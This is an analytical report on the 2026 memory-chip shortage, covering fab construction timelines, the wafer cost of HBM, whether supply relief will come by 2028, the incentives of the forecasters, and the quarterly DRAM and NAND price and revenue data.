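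Much of the investment announced in 2026 is for plants that can't add supply before 2028. In August, SK Hynix's board approved 35.2 trillion won for Yongin 2 and 19.1 trillion won for M17 (권 (2026), *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*). The company will spend the total, about $38 billion, over the years to 2031 (Evertiq (2026), *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea*). The four southwestern plants would cost Samsung and SK Hynix 800 trillion won, more than $500 billion, but the government aims only to have the industrial sites ready within five years. In June, SK Hynix announced that it had brought forward the timetable for the whole Yongin cluster by 12 years, but warned that even the faster schedule would not meet the AI demand it projected (Wang (2026), *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

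Samsung is the biggest uncertainty, because it is the largest memory maker and its dates are the least clear. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, expects the risk of a glut to come when the new factories start operating, but that could be in any of several years. Han describes SK Hynix's February 2027 cleanroom as ahead of its rivals' expansions. If so, Samsung is unlikely to open a comparable plant early enough to add much supply in 2027.

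CXMT could matter more to makers of PCs and phones than its size suggests. Jeongdong Choe, a senior vice president at TechInsights, told the parliamentary seminar that most of the company's added capacity would probably go to DDR and LPDDR for now, not HBM. CXMT has about 30% of the DRAM market inside China and almost none in North America. Williams (2026) writes in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that American companies short of conventional DRAM have to weigh their immediate needs against longer-term considerations. These companies could still benefit indirectly, because Chinese phone makers that buy from CXMT leave more of Samsung's chips for other buyers.

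### How HBM shrinks the supply of other memory

New plants have to make up for the output lost to HBM before they can add to the total, because HBM needs far more silicon than conventional DRAM for the same amount of memory. The wafer trade ratio measures the difference as the number of HBM wafers a maker must produce to get as much memory as from one wafer of conventional DRAM.

The ratio is above one for several reasons. HBM chips are larger for the same capacity, partly because they need room for the vertical connections that run through the stack. Some chips are also lost in stacking, since one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. In a hypothetical stack of twelve layers, each with a 99% chance of surviving assembly, the chance that the whole stack works is about 89% (0.99¹²).

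In December 2025 Micron gave the ratio as 3 to 1 against DDR5 and said it would increase with future generations of HBM. The company was then selling mainly HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, so 3 to 1 probably describes HBM3E. HBM4 went into volume production in 2026. Its ratio must be higher if Micron is right, but the company gave no figure for it, even when Mehrotra repeated in June that the ratio rises with each generation.

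Suppose the industry has 100 wafers, each of which yields one unit of conventional DRAM, and it moves 20 of them to HBM. If each unit of HBM takes three wafers, those 20 wafers yield 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7 units. Conventional output falls to 80 units, and total output falls to 86.7, a drop of about 13%, even though the industry uses the same number of wafers. In general, if each unit of HBM takes *r* times as many wafers as a unit of conventional DRAM, moving a share *x* of the wafers to HBM reduces total output by *x* × (1 − 1/*r*).

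HBM growth in 2027 matters more for when the shortage will ease. TrendForce forecasts that shipments will rise by 50–60% that year. The table shows the effect of 50% growth with no new wafers, first at the same ratio and then at an assumed 4 to 1 for a later generation.

| Case | Wafers for HBM | HBM output | Conventional output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No HBM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
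| 20 wafers moved, 3 to 1 | 20 | 6.7 | 80 | 86.7 |
| HBM output up 50%, 3 to 1 | 30 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| HBM output up 50%, 4 to 1 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 70 |

In the third case, the industry would need 10 extra wafers for every 100 it already has to keep conventional output at 80. In the fourth, it would need 20. In practice, denser chips offset part of this need by fitting more memory on each wafer. But some of a new plant's output will replace output from lines that have moved to HBM, and some will be HBM itself, so PC makers shouldn't assume that all of it will be additional DDR5.

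By Micron's figure, each gigabyte of HBM produced means about three fewer gigabytes of conventional DRAM, which supports Tan's explanation of the shortage. But memory makers chose to shift to HBM. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that all three large makers acknowledge favoring HBM and that SK Hynix favors it most. If HBM became less profitable, they could move some wafers back to conventional DRAM without building anything.

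### Why nobody ordered the plants earlier

If an expansion takes a little over three years, memory makers would have had to approve one by the end of 2022 to ease the shortage in early 2026. They had little reason to expand then, because people who had bought computers and phones during the pandemic had stopped buying them, and memory prices had collapsed. In the first quarter of 2023, the industry had 31 weeks of memory inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. The memory businesses of all three large makers lost money that year, so they cut production and postponed spending.

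Inventories returned to normal in 2024, but the signal to add capacity came later. TechInsights dates the surge in DRAM spot prices to May 2025. Micron, one of the three companies with the best view of demand, evidently underestimated the boom. It told investors in December 2025 that customers' plans for AI data centers had sharply raised its demand forecasts "over the last few months". It now expected the yearly HBM market to reach $100 billion in 2028, two years sooner than it had previously forecast.

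Adding three years to a plant's order date gives a rough check on the forecast. A plant ordered when spot prices took off in May 2025 would start production in mid-2028, and one ordered in December 2025 would start at the end of 2028 or later. Companies began the plants due in 2027 before the shortage and did not size them to meet it.

Memory makers also had reason to be cautious once prices rose, because shortages in their industry have often ended in gluts. When prices are high, every company decides to build, and the plants all open a few years later at about the same time, when demand may have weakened. Leaving a finished plant idle costs so much that its owner keeps it running even at low prices, which makes the glut worse. The companies then stop investing, which leads to the next shortage.

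CIGI describes the industry as still wary of another collapse. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), a September CSIS analysis, describes how demand for HBM has caused shortages in many industries, but also notes the risk of future overcapacity. In July, investors were already asking whether the expansion would produce too much DRAM by 2028, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026).

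This caution means that makers are partly choosing not to add capacity faster. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, says that producers' "deliberate supply discipline" has made the shortage worse, because they put profitability and advanced products ahead of volume. CSIS says suppliers and their shareholders benefit from the shortage. A maker with a gross margin of 87% has less reason than its customers to want the shortage to end soon.

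SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said in October that the company would construct its buildings earlier than planned but open the cleanrooms in stages, according to 정 and 황 (2026), in *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*. It will adjust tool installation and production growth to demand. Micron plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and more in the second, with most of the increase going to construction, according to 鲍, in *美光电话会*, a Chinese account of its September earnings call. Long-term agreements make such spending less risky because customers have promised to buy the chips.

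For 2026 and most of 2027, a shortage of cleanroom space limits new capacity more than the makers' caution does, because they can't install tools until cleanrooms are built. From 2028, when more of the buildings are ready, how fast they add capacity will depend much more on their own choices.

### Faster ways to make more memory

The quickest way to get more memory from an existing plant is to make the chips denser. Every few years, memory makers introduce a new process generation, or node, with smaller circuits, so each wafer holds more bits. Micron expected this to provide most of its growth in 2026. Its newest DRAM node, 1-gamma, was due to make up most of its bits in the second half of the year, and the next one should enter volume production in the second half of 2027.

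But each new node brings a smaller gain. Mehrotra said in June that node transitions now add fewer bits than they used to, so growth depends more on extra wafers and therefore on extra cleanrooms. Kim said much the same about SK Hynix, that raising output through smaller circuits was running into ever greater constraints. The effect on supply is easy to underestimate. If a new node yields 30% more bits per wafer and a company converts two-thirds of its wafers in a year, its output grows by 20%. If the gain is only 15%, the same work produces growth of 10%. (These percentages are invented.)

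The changeover also requires new equipment. The newest nodes rely increasingly on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for it. Micron signed a multiyear supply agreement with ASML. Howard, who follows the DRAM market at TechInsights, says tool deliveries and line conversions take years, as new plants do.

Memory makers can also convert NAND flash lines to DRAM. The two products need different tools but can share a building, and companies have been reassigning cleanroom space this way. This increases the supply of DRAM but leaves less flash for solid-state drives, and flash was also scarce in 2026. Micron named the loss of cleanroom space to DRAM as one of the reasons for the flash shortage, and it expected its own flash supply to grow more slowly that year than the industry's roughly 20%.

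The most effective way to add capacity sooner is to buy an existing cleanroom, as Micron did at Tongluo in Taiwan. In June 2026, Micron described the site as newly acquired and said it expected sizeable shipments from the existing building by mid-2027, about a quarter earlier than first planned. That is a wait of roughly a year, compared with three or more for Idaho. The number of suitable buildings for sale limits this approach. Micron is already building a second cleanroom of similar size at Tongluo, which suggests that it couldn't find enough ready-made space elsewhere.

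Together, these measures could still raise DRAM output by more than 20% in 2026 without a major new plant, an increase that might have been enough to meet demand in an ordinary year.

### Does the schedule lead to 2028?

The published dates fit the forecast that Tan passed on. Seven weeks before the Cisco summit, Micron had told investors that the first Idaho wafers would arrive in mid-2027 and the second plant would be operational by the end of 2028. Because a new plant takes time to ramp up, those dates already implied that large amounts of new DRAM would not reach customers before 2028. Micron said publicly only that the shortage would last "through and beyond calendar 2026", while the makers who spoke to Tan gave a later and more specific date.

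Two research firms reached similar conclusions within a month of Tan's interview. Masters (2026) of Gartner wrote in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* that new capacity would not materially rebalance supply before 2028. Hwang (2026) of Counterpoint called 2028 the likely turning point in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, because a new wave of production sites would begin to ramp up. Both presumably relied on the same company timetables, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be.

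This schedule makes relief at the very start of 2028 much less likely. Suppose a plant, roughly modeled on Idaho 1, reaches 20% of its planned output by the end of 2027 and climbs evenly to 100% by the end of 2028. It would average only 30% of planned output in the first quarter of 2028 and 60% over the whole year. Yongin starts later, with its first production wafers due in the last quarter of 2027. Those wafers take months to process, package and test, so most of the chips will reach customers in 2028.

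The next group of plants should add most of its capacity in 2029. Idaho 2 will produce its first wafers in late 2028, and if it ramps like Idaho 1, most of its output growth will come the following year. SK Hynix expects to complete the building for Yongin's second phase in June 2028. If tool installation takes as long as in the first phase, production would begin in early 2029, or somewhat sooner if the company again opens a cleanroom before the building is finished.

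New supply should therefore become noticeable during 2028, more in the second half than the first, and grow in 2029. The factory dates support Tan's warning fairly well if it is read strictly, as saying there will be no relief before 2028. The popular reading, that the shortage will end in 2028, also requires an assumption about demand. Micron said in June that supply would improve "gradually in 2028" but that it could not see when supply would catch up. In September it told investors that it saw no point at which supply and demand would balance, even counting the cleanrooms the industry was planning. Micron profits from that belief, but it was also committing billions of dollars to new buildings, which would be a poor investment if it expected a glut.

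The shortage could also end before 2028 if demand falls. Factories take years to build, but AI companies can cut their orders in a few months, and customers with large stocks can stop buying almost at once. The 2023 glut began when buyers cut their orders, without a sudden wave of new plants.

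## How was the forecast judged in the months after it was made?

The 2028 date was already public when Tan passed it on. About four weeks earlier, Zuhair's *Micron Exclusive* had quoted Christopher Moore, a marketing vice president in Micron's phone and PC business, on when the company's new factories would help ease the shortage. eeNews Europe places the interview during CES, the electronics trade show in early January. TrendForce summarized it on 12 January in *Micron Reportedly Sees Memory Crunch Through 2028* (2026).

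Moore's 2028 date was for one plant, Micron's first Idaho factory, which he said would start up in mid-2027 but would not have "meaningful output" until 2028. In a subheading, Zuhair generalized this to a claim that memory shortages would not improve before 2028. TrendForce wrote in its headline that the crunch would last "through 2028", which is a year longer if taken literally. Moore also had a reason to describe the problem as long and industrywide, because many PC enthusiasts were angry that Micron was closing Crucial. He told Zuhair that the shortage was "not a Micron issue, it's an industry issue".

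Tan's remark added new information because he had heard the date from at least two memory makers, so at least one besides Micron must have held the same view.

In public, Micron's senior executives were vaguer. In mid-January Manish Bhatia, Micron's operations chief, called the shortage "really unprecedented" and said it had accelerated over the past quarter, but he only repeated the company's December forecast that it would last beyond 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Micron Says AI-Driven Memory Crunch Is ‘Unprecedented’* (2026). On 22 May Mehrotra went only slightly further, saying the shortage would continue "well beyond" 2026, according to Beren's *Micron’s 50% Problem* (2026). Investors can hold a listed company to a date it gives them, which may be why the makers were more specific when they talked to Tan.

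Companies that depend on memory mostly spoke about 2026. On 22 January Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, told investors that rising prices for components such as DRAM and NAND flash could limit Intel's revenue that year, especially from PCs. Tan's prepared remarks for the same call, published in Tan and Zinsner's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), do not mention the shortage.

One slide in IDC's *The Role of Silicon, Enabling Technologies, and Networking in AI-Ready Infrastructure* (2026) collects remarks by eleven executives. Tim Cook of Apple saw memory prices "increasing significantly". Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, expected memory to constrain phone makers "in the coming quarters", and Jeff Clarke of Dell said he had never seen costs rise so fast. Nobody on the slide gives an end date for the shortage, and Tan's quotation ends at "as far as I know" and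 omits 2028.

On 28 January, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have to build its own factory for processors, memory and packaging to avoid a "probable constraint in three or four years", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026). That would be 2029 or 2030, later than Tan's date of 2028, though Musk meant chips of every kind.

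### What analysts expected

On 2 February, the day before Tan spoke, Counterpoint Research (2026) wrote that memory shortages would last "until at least 2026". Two weeks later its analyst MS Hwang told Bloomberg that electronics, telecom and car companies would be short of DRAM "throughout the year" (Mochizuki, 2026, *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis*). By early March Hwang was calling 2028 the likely turning point.

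In March, PC Gamer's *There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half* covered less definite findings from Counterpoint. According to the article, the shortage was unlikely to end before the last half of 2027. The full headline goes further and rules out a price correction in that half-year. Both could be right, since supply may catch up some months before prices fall. Most of Counterpoint's forecasts give only the earliest date the shortage could end, so they don't contradict one another, but that date moved by a year or more within weeks.

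Gartner was more pessimistic than Tan about DRAM. According to the abstract that Masters published on 24 February, supply would stay tight through 2027 for NAND flash and through 2030 for DRAM. Gartner also expected that new capacity would not rebalance supply before 2028. Flash buyers could therefore get relief in 2028, while DRAM would stay tight until the end of 2030, even if supply began to improve in 2028. This agrees with a strict reading of Tan's warning but contradicts the popular version, in which the whole shortage ends in 2028.

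Jukan Choi, an analyst who often posts chip-industry leaks, also began to doubt that the shortage would end as soon as 2028. According to Tom's Guide, he wrote on 11 February that he had just given someone 2028 as the answer but might have to revise it. He had compared the rapid growth of AI investment with the growth of DRAM capacity in figures from SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chip factories.

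TechInsights came closest to openly disagreeing with Tan. The firm expected DRAM prices to peak in 2026, settle in 2027 and rise again in 2028, according to AllMind AI's *Buckle up, memory prices aren’t easing anytime soon*, a machine-written summary of a press report. If "settle" means that prices fall, buyers would get some relief a year before Tan's date and then lose it in 2028. The forecast is compatible with Tan's if prices only stop rising, because they would still be very high in 2027.

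Cooper (2026), in *DRAM Will Double or Triple From Here*, agreed with an analyst named Patel (not Cisco's Jeetu Patel) that supply could not catch up before 2028. But he warned investors that the conditions Patel described usually come before a glut.

The research firm SemiAnalysis explained that memory makers keep moving to newer processes even when demand weakens, so their output can keep growing during a downturn. A wafer made with the 1c process holds about 70% more bits than one made with 1a, two generations older, or roughly 30% more per generation. If AI companies cut their orders in 2027, the shortage could therefore ease before most of the new factories were running.

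| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | Moore, Micron | No meaningful output from the first Idaho plant until 2028 |
| Probably early in the year | TechInsights | DRAM prices peak in 2026, settle in 2027, rise again in 2028 |
| 2 February | Counterpoint Research | Shortage until at least 2026 |
| 3 February | Tan, citing memory makers | No relief until 2028 |
| 11 February | Choi | 2028, perhaps later |
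| 24 February | Gartner | No material rebalancing before 2028; tight through 2027 for NAND flash and 2030 for DRAM |
| By early March | Hwang, Counterpoint | 2028 the likely turning point |
| By mid-March | Counterpoint | Shortage unlikely to end before the second half of 2027 |
| 23 April | Patel, cited by Cooper | Supply cannot catch up before 2028 |
| 22 May | Mehrotra, Micron | Shortage "well beyond" 2026 |

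TrendForce expected demand for HBM to grow 70% in 2026 and HBM's share of DRAM wafers to rise from 19% to 23%, according to Mochizuki. Conventional DRAM's share would then fall from 81% to 77%, a loss of about 5% of its wafers if the total stayed the same. That loss is modest for a year in which prices rose so steeply, so much of the pressure must have come from AI companies buying conventional memory and from other buyers rushing to do the same.

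### Share prices on 3 and 4 February

There is no good evidence that Tan's remark moved share prices. On 3 February, the day he spoke, an index of US-listed chip companies fell 2.1% and Nvidia fell 2.9%. Briefing.com's *Stock market faces pullback amid weakness in tech* (2026) linked the losses to general unease about AI shares and noted a report that OpenAI was looking at alternatives to Nvidia's chips. The next day AMD, which makes processors for PCs and servers, fell 17.3% (Choe and Lichtenberg, *S&P rings up 5th loss in 6 days*, 2026). Reuters' *Wall Street ends down as AI worries slam tech stocks* (2026) attributed that fall to AMD's sales forecast. Neither the Briefing.com article nor Choe and Lichtenberg's mentions Tan.

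Shares in the memory makers would be a better test. Trading in Seoul opened on 4 February, when it was still the afternoon of the summit in San Francisco. Samsung rose about 1% and passed a market value of 1,000 trillion won for the first time, but SK Hynix slipped 0.4%, according to the Asia Business Daily. The Korean market as a whole gained 1.6%. If investors had taken Tan's date as news that prices would stay high for two more years, SK Hynix should have gained at least as much as the market.

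Intel's announcement of its work with Saimemory gave its shares another reason to rise, and they gained about 5% in overnight trading afterward, according to eWeek's *Intel Teams Up With SoftBank Subsidiary on Next-Gen AI Memory*.

Investors reacted when companies blamed memory for their own results. Late on 4 February, Qualcomm's shares fell more than 9% and those of the chip designer Arm fell almost 8%. SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Qualcomm and Arm slide following latest earnings reports* (2026) cited concern about memory supply. The following week Cisco, which had hosted Tan's interview, cited memory costs when it gave a weak profit outlook, and its shares had their worst fall in nearly four years.

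### What the memory makers had to gain

Memory makers profit when their customers expect scarcity, because frightened buyers order early and bargain less. Kelt Reeves, who runs the PC builder Falcon Northwest, told Bloomberg that Micron's decision to close Crucial started a "stampede" for stock that pushed prices to new highs in January. Suh Young-hwan, who owns three PC shops in Seoul, thought it wiser to hold off on business because prices would almost certainly be higher the next day. When buyers rush and dealers wait, prices rise immediately, even if production hasn't changed. A warning of two more years of shortage can have the same effect even if it turns out to be wrong.

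Fear of scarcity also helps to sell long-term agreements. 3DTested reported that in December 2025 Micron was already working on multi-year supply commitments. Mehrotra later said that its five-year agreements gave the company "assurance of demand", according to Webull. Samsung seems to have preferred shorter commitments at first. A manager at a laptop maker told Bloomberg that Samsung had begun reviewing its contracts about once a quarter instead of once a year. Short contracts benefit a seller while prices are rising, so the quarterly reviews suggest that Samsung expected further rises soon. Micron's longer agreements protect it if the boom ends and prices fall.

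The makers may also have overestimated demand, even if they reported it honestly. In December, and again in May, Mehrotra said Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of what some key customers wanted. The brokerage GF Securities estimated in February that total demand exceeded supply by just 4% for DRAM and 3% for NAND flash, although the real gap was probably larger because some industries were low on stock. The two figures measure different things, since Micron's key customers include fast-growing AI companies and GF Securities covered the whole market. But customers who expect to receive only part of an order also have a reason to ask for more than they need. A company that needs 100 modules and expects to get two-thirds of its order might order 150. The supplier would then deliver 100 and record that it met two-thirds of demand, even though the customer had everything it needed. Counterpoint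 saw panic buying in the car industry in February, so some orders were probably inflated in this way.

However, the makers see orders and factory schedules that outsiders don't. Exaggerating the shortage also encourages customers to look for other suppliers. Musk was talking about building a factory, and Zuhair mentions reports that HP might put memory from China's CXMT in its computers. A maker that expected plenty of memory in 2027 would have had good reason to reassure such customers.

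### What Intel had to gain

Tan's warning was bad news for Intel, and people are usually more believable when they say something that could hurt their own business. A memory shortage holds down PC sales, and PCs brought in $8.2 billion of Intel's $13.7 billion revenue in the last quarter of 2025.

In early 2026, though, the memory shortage hurt Intel less than it normally would have, because Intel's own processors were in short supply. Zinsner said the company had used up its spare stock and was giving servers priority over PCs, so it would have lost some PC sales even if memory had been cheap. The memory shortage, which other companies had caused, was also a convenient explanation for weak PC revenue later in the year.

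Intel also had an interest in new kinds of memory. Its agreement with Saimemory, signed on 2 February, became public on the day of Tan's interview. SoftBank (2026) describes Saimemory as a wholly owned subsidiary of SoftBank Corp., so Intel has no shares in it. The two companies are developing Z-Angle Memory, which stacks DRAM chips as HBM does but is meant to have more capacity and use less power. TrendForce's *Intel Reenters DRAM Race* (2026) reports that Intel supplies the technology, which it developed in a US government research program, and Saimemory leads development and sales. Test versions had eight layers of DRAM on a base layer. SoftBank planned to spend about 3 billion yen (roughly $20 million) to reach a prototype, while a large memory factory costs hundreds of times as much.

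If memory is the bottleneck for AI, as Tan said, a new design such as Z-Angle Memory becomes easier to promote. But the date he gave did little to help the project, because sales were not due until fiscal 2029, which begins in April 2029, after the shortage he predicted would have ended.

Tan's interest in memory became clearer in August, six months after the forecast. He said he had long avoided investing in memory because it was a commodity, but that new technology had changed his mind, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Hints at Memory Reentry* (2026). Club386's *Intel eyes return to RAM business* quotes him describing "some of the new memory architecture" as one of his "pet projects". He also noted that Intel had hired Seok-Hee Lee, a former chief executive of SK Hynix. Tan was thinking about new designs, such as memory stacked on top of a processor, and gave no sign that Intel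 would make ordinary DRAM again. His comments show that he was not a neutral observer of the memory market, but they don't suggest that he invented or stretched the date, which Moore had given before him.

### How much the agreement should count

By the end of May, Gartner, Hwang and Patel had all named 2028, as Moore and Tan had earlier, but much of their information must have come from the same few companies. In June, IDC openly supported its own outlook with the memory producers' public guidance, which it called "not analyst projection". After the summit, theCUBE Research wrote that Tan's date matched one of its predictions, but it had predicted only that memory constraints would last well past 2026.

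Several matching forecasts are stronger evidence if they are independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the shortage will last until 2028, and that a well-informed forecaster is twice as likely to predict this if it is true as if it is false. One such forecast raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Three such forecasts made independently raise them to 8 to 1, or 89%. If the second and third forecasters simply repeat the first, the odds stay at 2 to 1. The forecasts of early 2026 fall between these cases, because analysts also had their own models and talked to buyers.

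Shared sources are less of a problem for the supply half of the forecast. Anyone can compare a memory maker's timetable with progress at the building site, and a company that says its factory will open in 2027 has little to gain from being wrong. The demand half is harder to check. The best evidence from outside the memory industry was spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which Mochizuki put at about $360 billion in 2025 and an estimated $650 billion in 2026. This spending strongly supports a shortage in 2026, but the companies had not committed to a level of spending for 2028.

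So analysts who knew the same factory schedules could still disagree about when the shortage would end. According to SemiMedia's *Memory chip prices may peak sooner as AI-driven rally faces demand risks* (2026), most on Wall Street in early June expected supply to stay tight only until about mid-2027. Gartner's date for DRAM was more than three years later.

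## What happened to memory prices after the warning?

DRAM contract prices almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026, when Tan gave his warning, and rose by more than half in the second. They kept rising from July, but much more slowly. NAND flash prices followed a similar pattern until November, when the price of one common type fell for the first time in 23 months.

### Contract prices, quarter by quarter

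Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by about 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), published in June. This was slightly more than TrendForce had forecast on 2 February, the day before the Cisco summit, when its *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) predicted rises of 90–95% for conventional DRAM and 55–60% for NAND flash. The firm had earlier expected DRAM prices to rise by only 55–60%, according to Rojas (2026) in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*.

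TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast that prices would rise 58–63% for DRAM and 70–75% for flash in the second quarter. Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update* reported that flash contracts then settled at higher prices than expected.

Price rises began to slow in the third quarter. In July, TrendForce forecast that prices would rise 13–18% for DRAM and 10–15% for flash that quarter (*AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*, 2026). For the fourth quarter, it forecast rises of 10–15% for DRAM and 15–20% for flash (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). TrendForce repeated the DRAM forecast in Seoul on 18 November (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026), but by the end of the month it had cut the flash forecast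 to 8–13% (권, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, 2026).

The table shows price changes from the previous quarter. The later first-quarter figure for flash comes from Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Conventional DRAM, forecast | Conventional DRAM, later figure | NAND flash, forecast | NAND flash, later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
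| First | 90–95% | 93–98% (result) | 55–60% | about 60% |
| Second | 58–63% | – | 70–75% | higher than expected |
| Third | 13–18% | 13–18% (estimate) | 10–15% | – |
| Fourth | 10–15% | 10–15% (forecast unchanged) | 15–20% | 8–13% (forecast cut) |

Prices probably rose faster in the third quarter than the table suggests. The industry's DRAM revenue grew by 24.5% that quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). TrendForce had estimated that the average price of all DRAM, including HBM, rose by 8–13%. Both figures can be right only if shipments grew by 10–15%, yet TrendForce attributed the higher revenue mainly to contract prices.

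Flash prices also seem to have risen. SK Hynix shipped slightly less flash than in the second quarter but earned 24.1% more from it, according to 박 (2026), in *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점*. Its average flash price must therefore have risen by more than 24%, partly because it sold more of its expensive high-capacity drives.

Some buyers also faced bigger increases than the average. Simon Chen, chairman of the Taiwanese company ADATA, said in July that memory makers had told customers that third-quarter prices would rise 20–30% for DRAM and 35–40% for flash (TrendForce News' *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026)). ADATA buys chips and assembles them into memory modules and drives. It has much less bargaining power than a hyperscaler, so Chen and TrendForce could both have been right about the buyers they were describing.

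### How high prices went

Quarterly percentage changes make the second half of 2026 look easier for buyers than it was. A 90% rise followed by a 60% rise triples a price, and smaller increases after that don't bring it back down.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to TrendForce's figures, with the average contract price in the last quarter of 2025 set at 100. It uses the latest figure for each quarter and the midpoint of any range.

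| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 100 | 100 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 196 | 160 |
| Second quarter | 314 | 276 |
| Third quarter | 362 | 311 |
| Fourth quarter (forecast) | 408 | 343 |

By the end of 2026, a large buyer was paying about four times as much for conventional DRAM as a year earlier. The multiple is 3.79 using the bottom of every range and 4.38 using the top.

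TrendForce attributed part of the slowdown to the higher starting point, since the same increase in dollars is a smaller percentage of a bigger price. That explains only some of the slowdown, because the DRAM index also gained fewer points, just under 50 in the third quarter compared with 118 in the second. Another 118-point gain in the third quarter would have been a rise of 38%, more than twice what TrendForce estimated.

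Other measures show a smaller increase over the year. Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says DRAM prices had more than doubled since the end of 2025 and had set records for ten months in a row. Much of the difference is probably due to the starting point, because prices were climbing fast in late 2025 and were higher in December than the average for the whole quarter. The measures may also cover different types of chip, since TrendForce's average includes server memory, where demand was strongest.

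A small shortage was enough to raise prices this much. In March, Gartner's *Forecast* (Pant, 2026) projected that DRAM supply would fall 6.3% short of demand in 2026 and that prices would rise by 125%. A company with a half-finished data center will pay very high prices for the last few percent of the memory it needs, so the price rises until other buyers cut back. Gartner expected demand for memory in phones and PCs, measured in gigabytes, to fall by 7%.

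Gartner's prediction that DRAM revenue would grow by 151% in 2026 was too low. In November, TrendForce forecast revenue of $1.15 trillion for 2027, an increase of 69%, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. That implies about $680 billion for 2026. The industry earned $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). Even if it had earned that much in every quarter of 2025, the year's total would have been $214 billion, so revenue more than tripled in 2026.

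### Contract, spot and retail prices

Contract prices usually hold for a quarter, so they react slowly. Prices often turn first on the spot market, where traders and module makers buy parts they lack or sell those they don't need. But that market is small enough for a few nervous sellers to move the price. The retail price of a finished module also depends on what the shop paid for its stock and whether customers are willing to wait.

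Retail prices of DDR5 memory kits fell in the United States and China in March 2026, according to TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*, just as TrendForce was forecasting another steep rise in contract prices. One likely reason for the drop is that PC enthusiasts had rushed to buy in January, leaving fewer customers in March. Memory makers were about to charge their biggest customers over 50% more, so the cheaper kits were not a sign that the shortage was ending.

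DDR5 spot prices were still reaching records in July, even as contract price increases slowed (Han, 2026, *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*). In early August, spot prices were rising more slowly and little memory was changing hands, because buyers and sellers could not agree on prices (TrendForce, 2026, *DRAM Market Bulletin*).

By mid-November, spot prices were falling. Sellers cut prices to clear their stock, but buyers held off, hoping for further cuts, according to 서 (2026) in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*. DDR4, the generation before DDR5, was the weakest.

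Spot prices were well above contract prices, so memory makers could raise contract prices again and still undercut the spot market. Rojas reports that an ordinary 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs cost $27.50 under contract in October, up from $26 in September. 권 reports that the same type of chip cost $42.71 on the spot market on 27 November, 55% more than the October contract price.

The contract price of PC memory rose again in November, to another record. It was the eighth monthly increase in a row, but a smaller one because PC sales were weak (Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026)). Rojas counts October's increase as the nineteenth in a row. The counts may differ because a month without any change would break one but not the other.

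### What the memory makers earned

The memory makers' revenue is a second measure of the shortage. The table gives TrendForce's estimates of DRAM revenue in billions of dollars. The second-quarter figures come from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), and the three companies' figures for 2025 are calculated from their growth rates in the next quarter.

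| Quarter | All DRAM | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.6 | 19.3 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 97.0 | 37.3 | 28.0 | 21.8 |
| Second quarter | 154.7 | 61.0 | 38.6 | 36.0 |
| Third quarter | 192.6 | 72.8 | 55.3 | 39.8 |

The industry's revenue multiplied by 3.6 in three quarters, about as much as the contract price of conventional DRAM, so almost all of the extra money came from higher prices. Counterpoint reached the same conclusion after finding that third-quarter revenue had risen by 369% from a year earlier and shipments by only about 4% (TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*), which implies that the average price per bit was about 4.5 times as high.

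Shipment growth of 4% is surprisingly low, since Micron had expected the industry to ship over 20% more DRAM in 2026 than in 2025. The makers may have sold from stock in 2025, which would have raised that year's shipments above production. By 2026 they had little stock left to sell. The new chips may also have been arriving later in the year than Micron had hoped.

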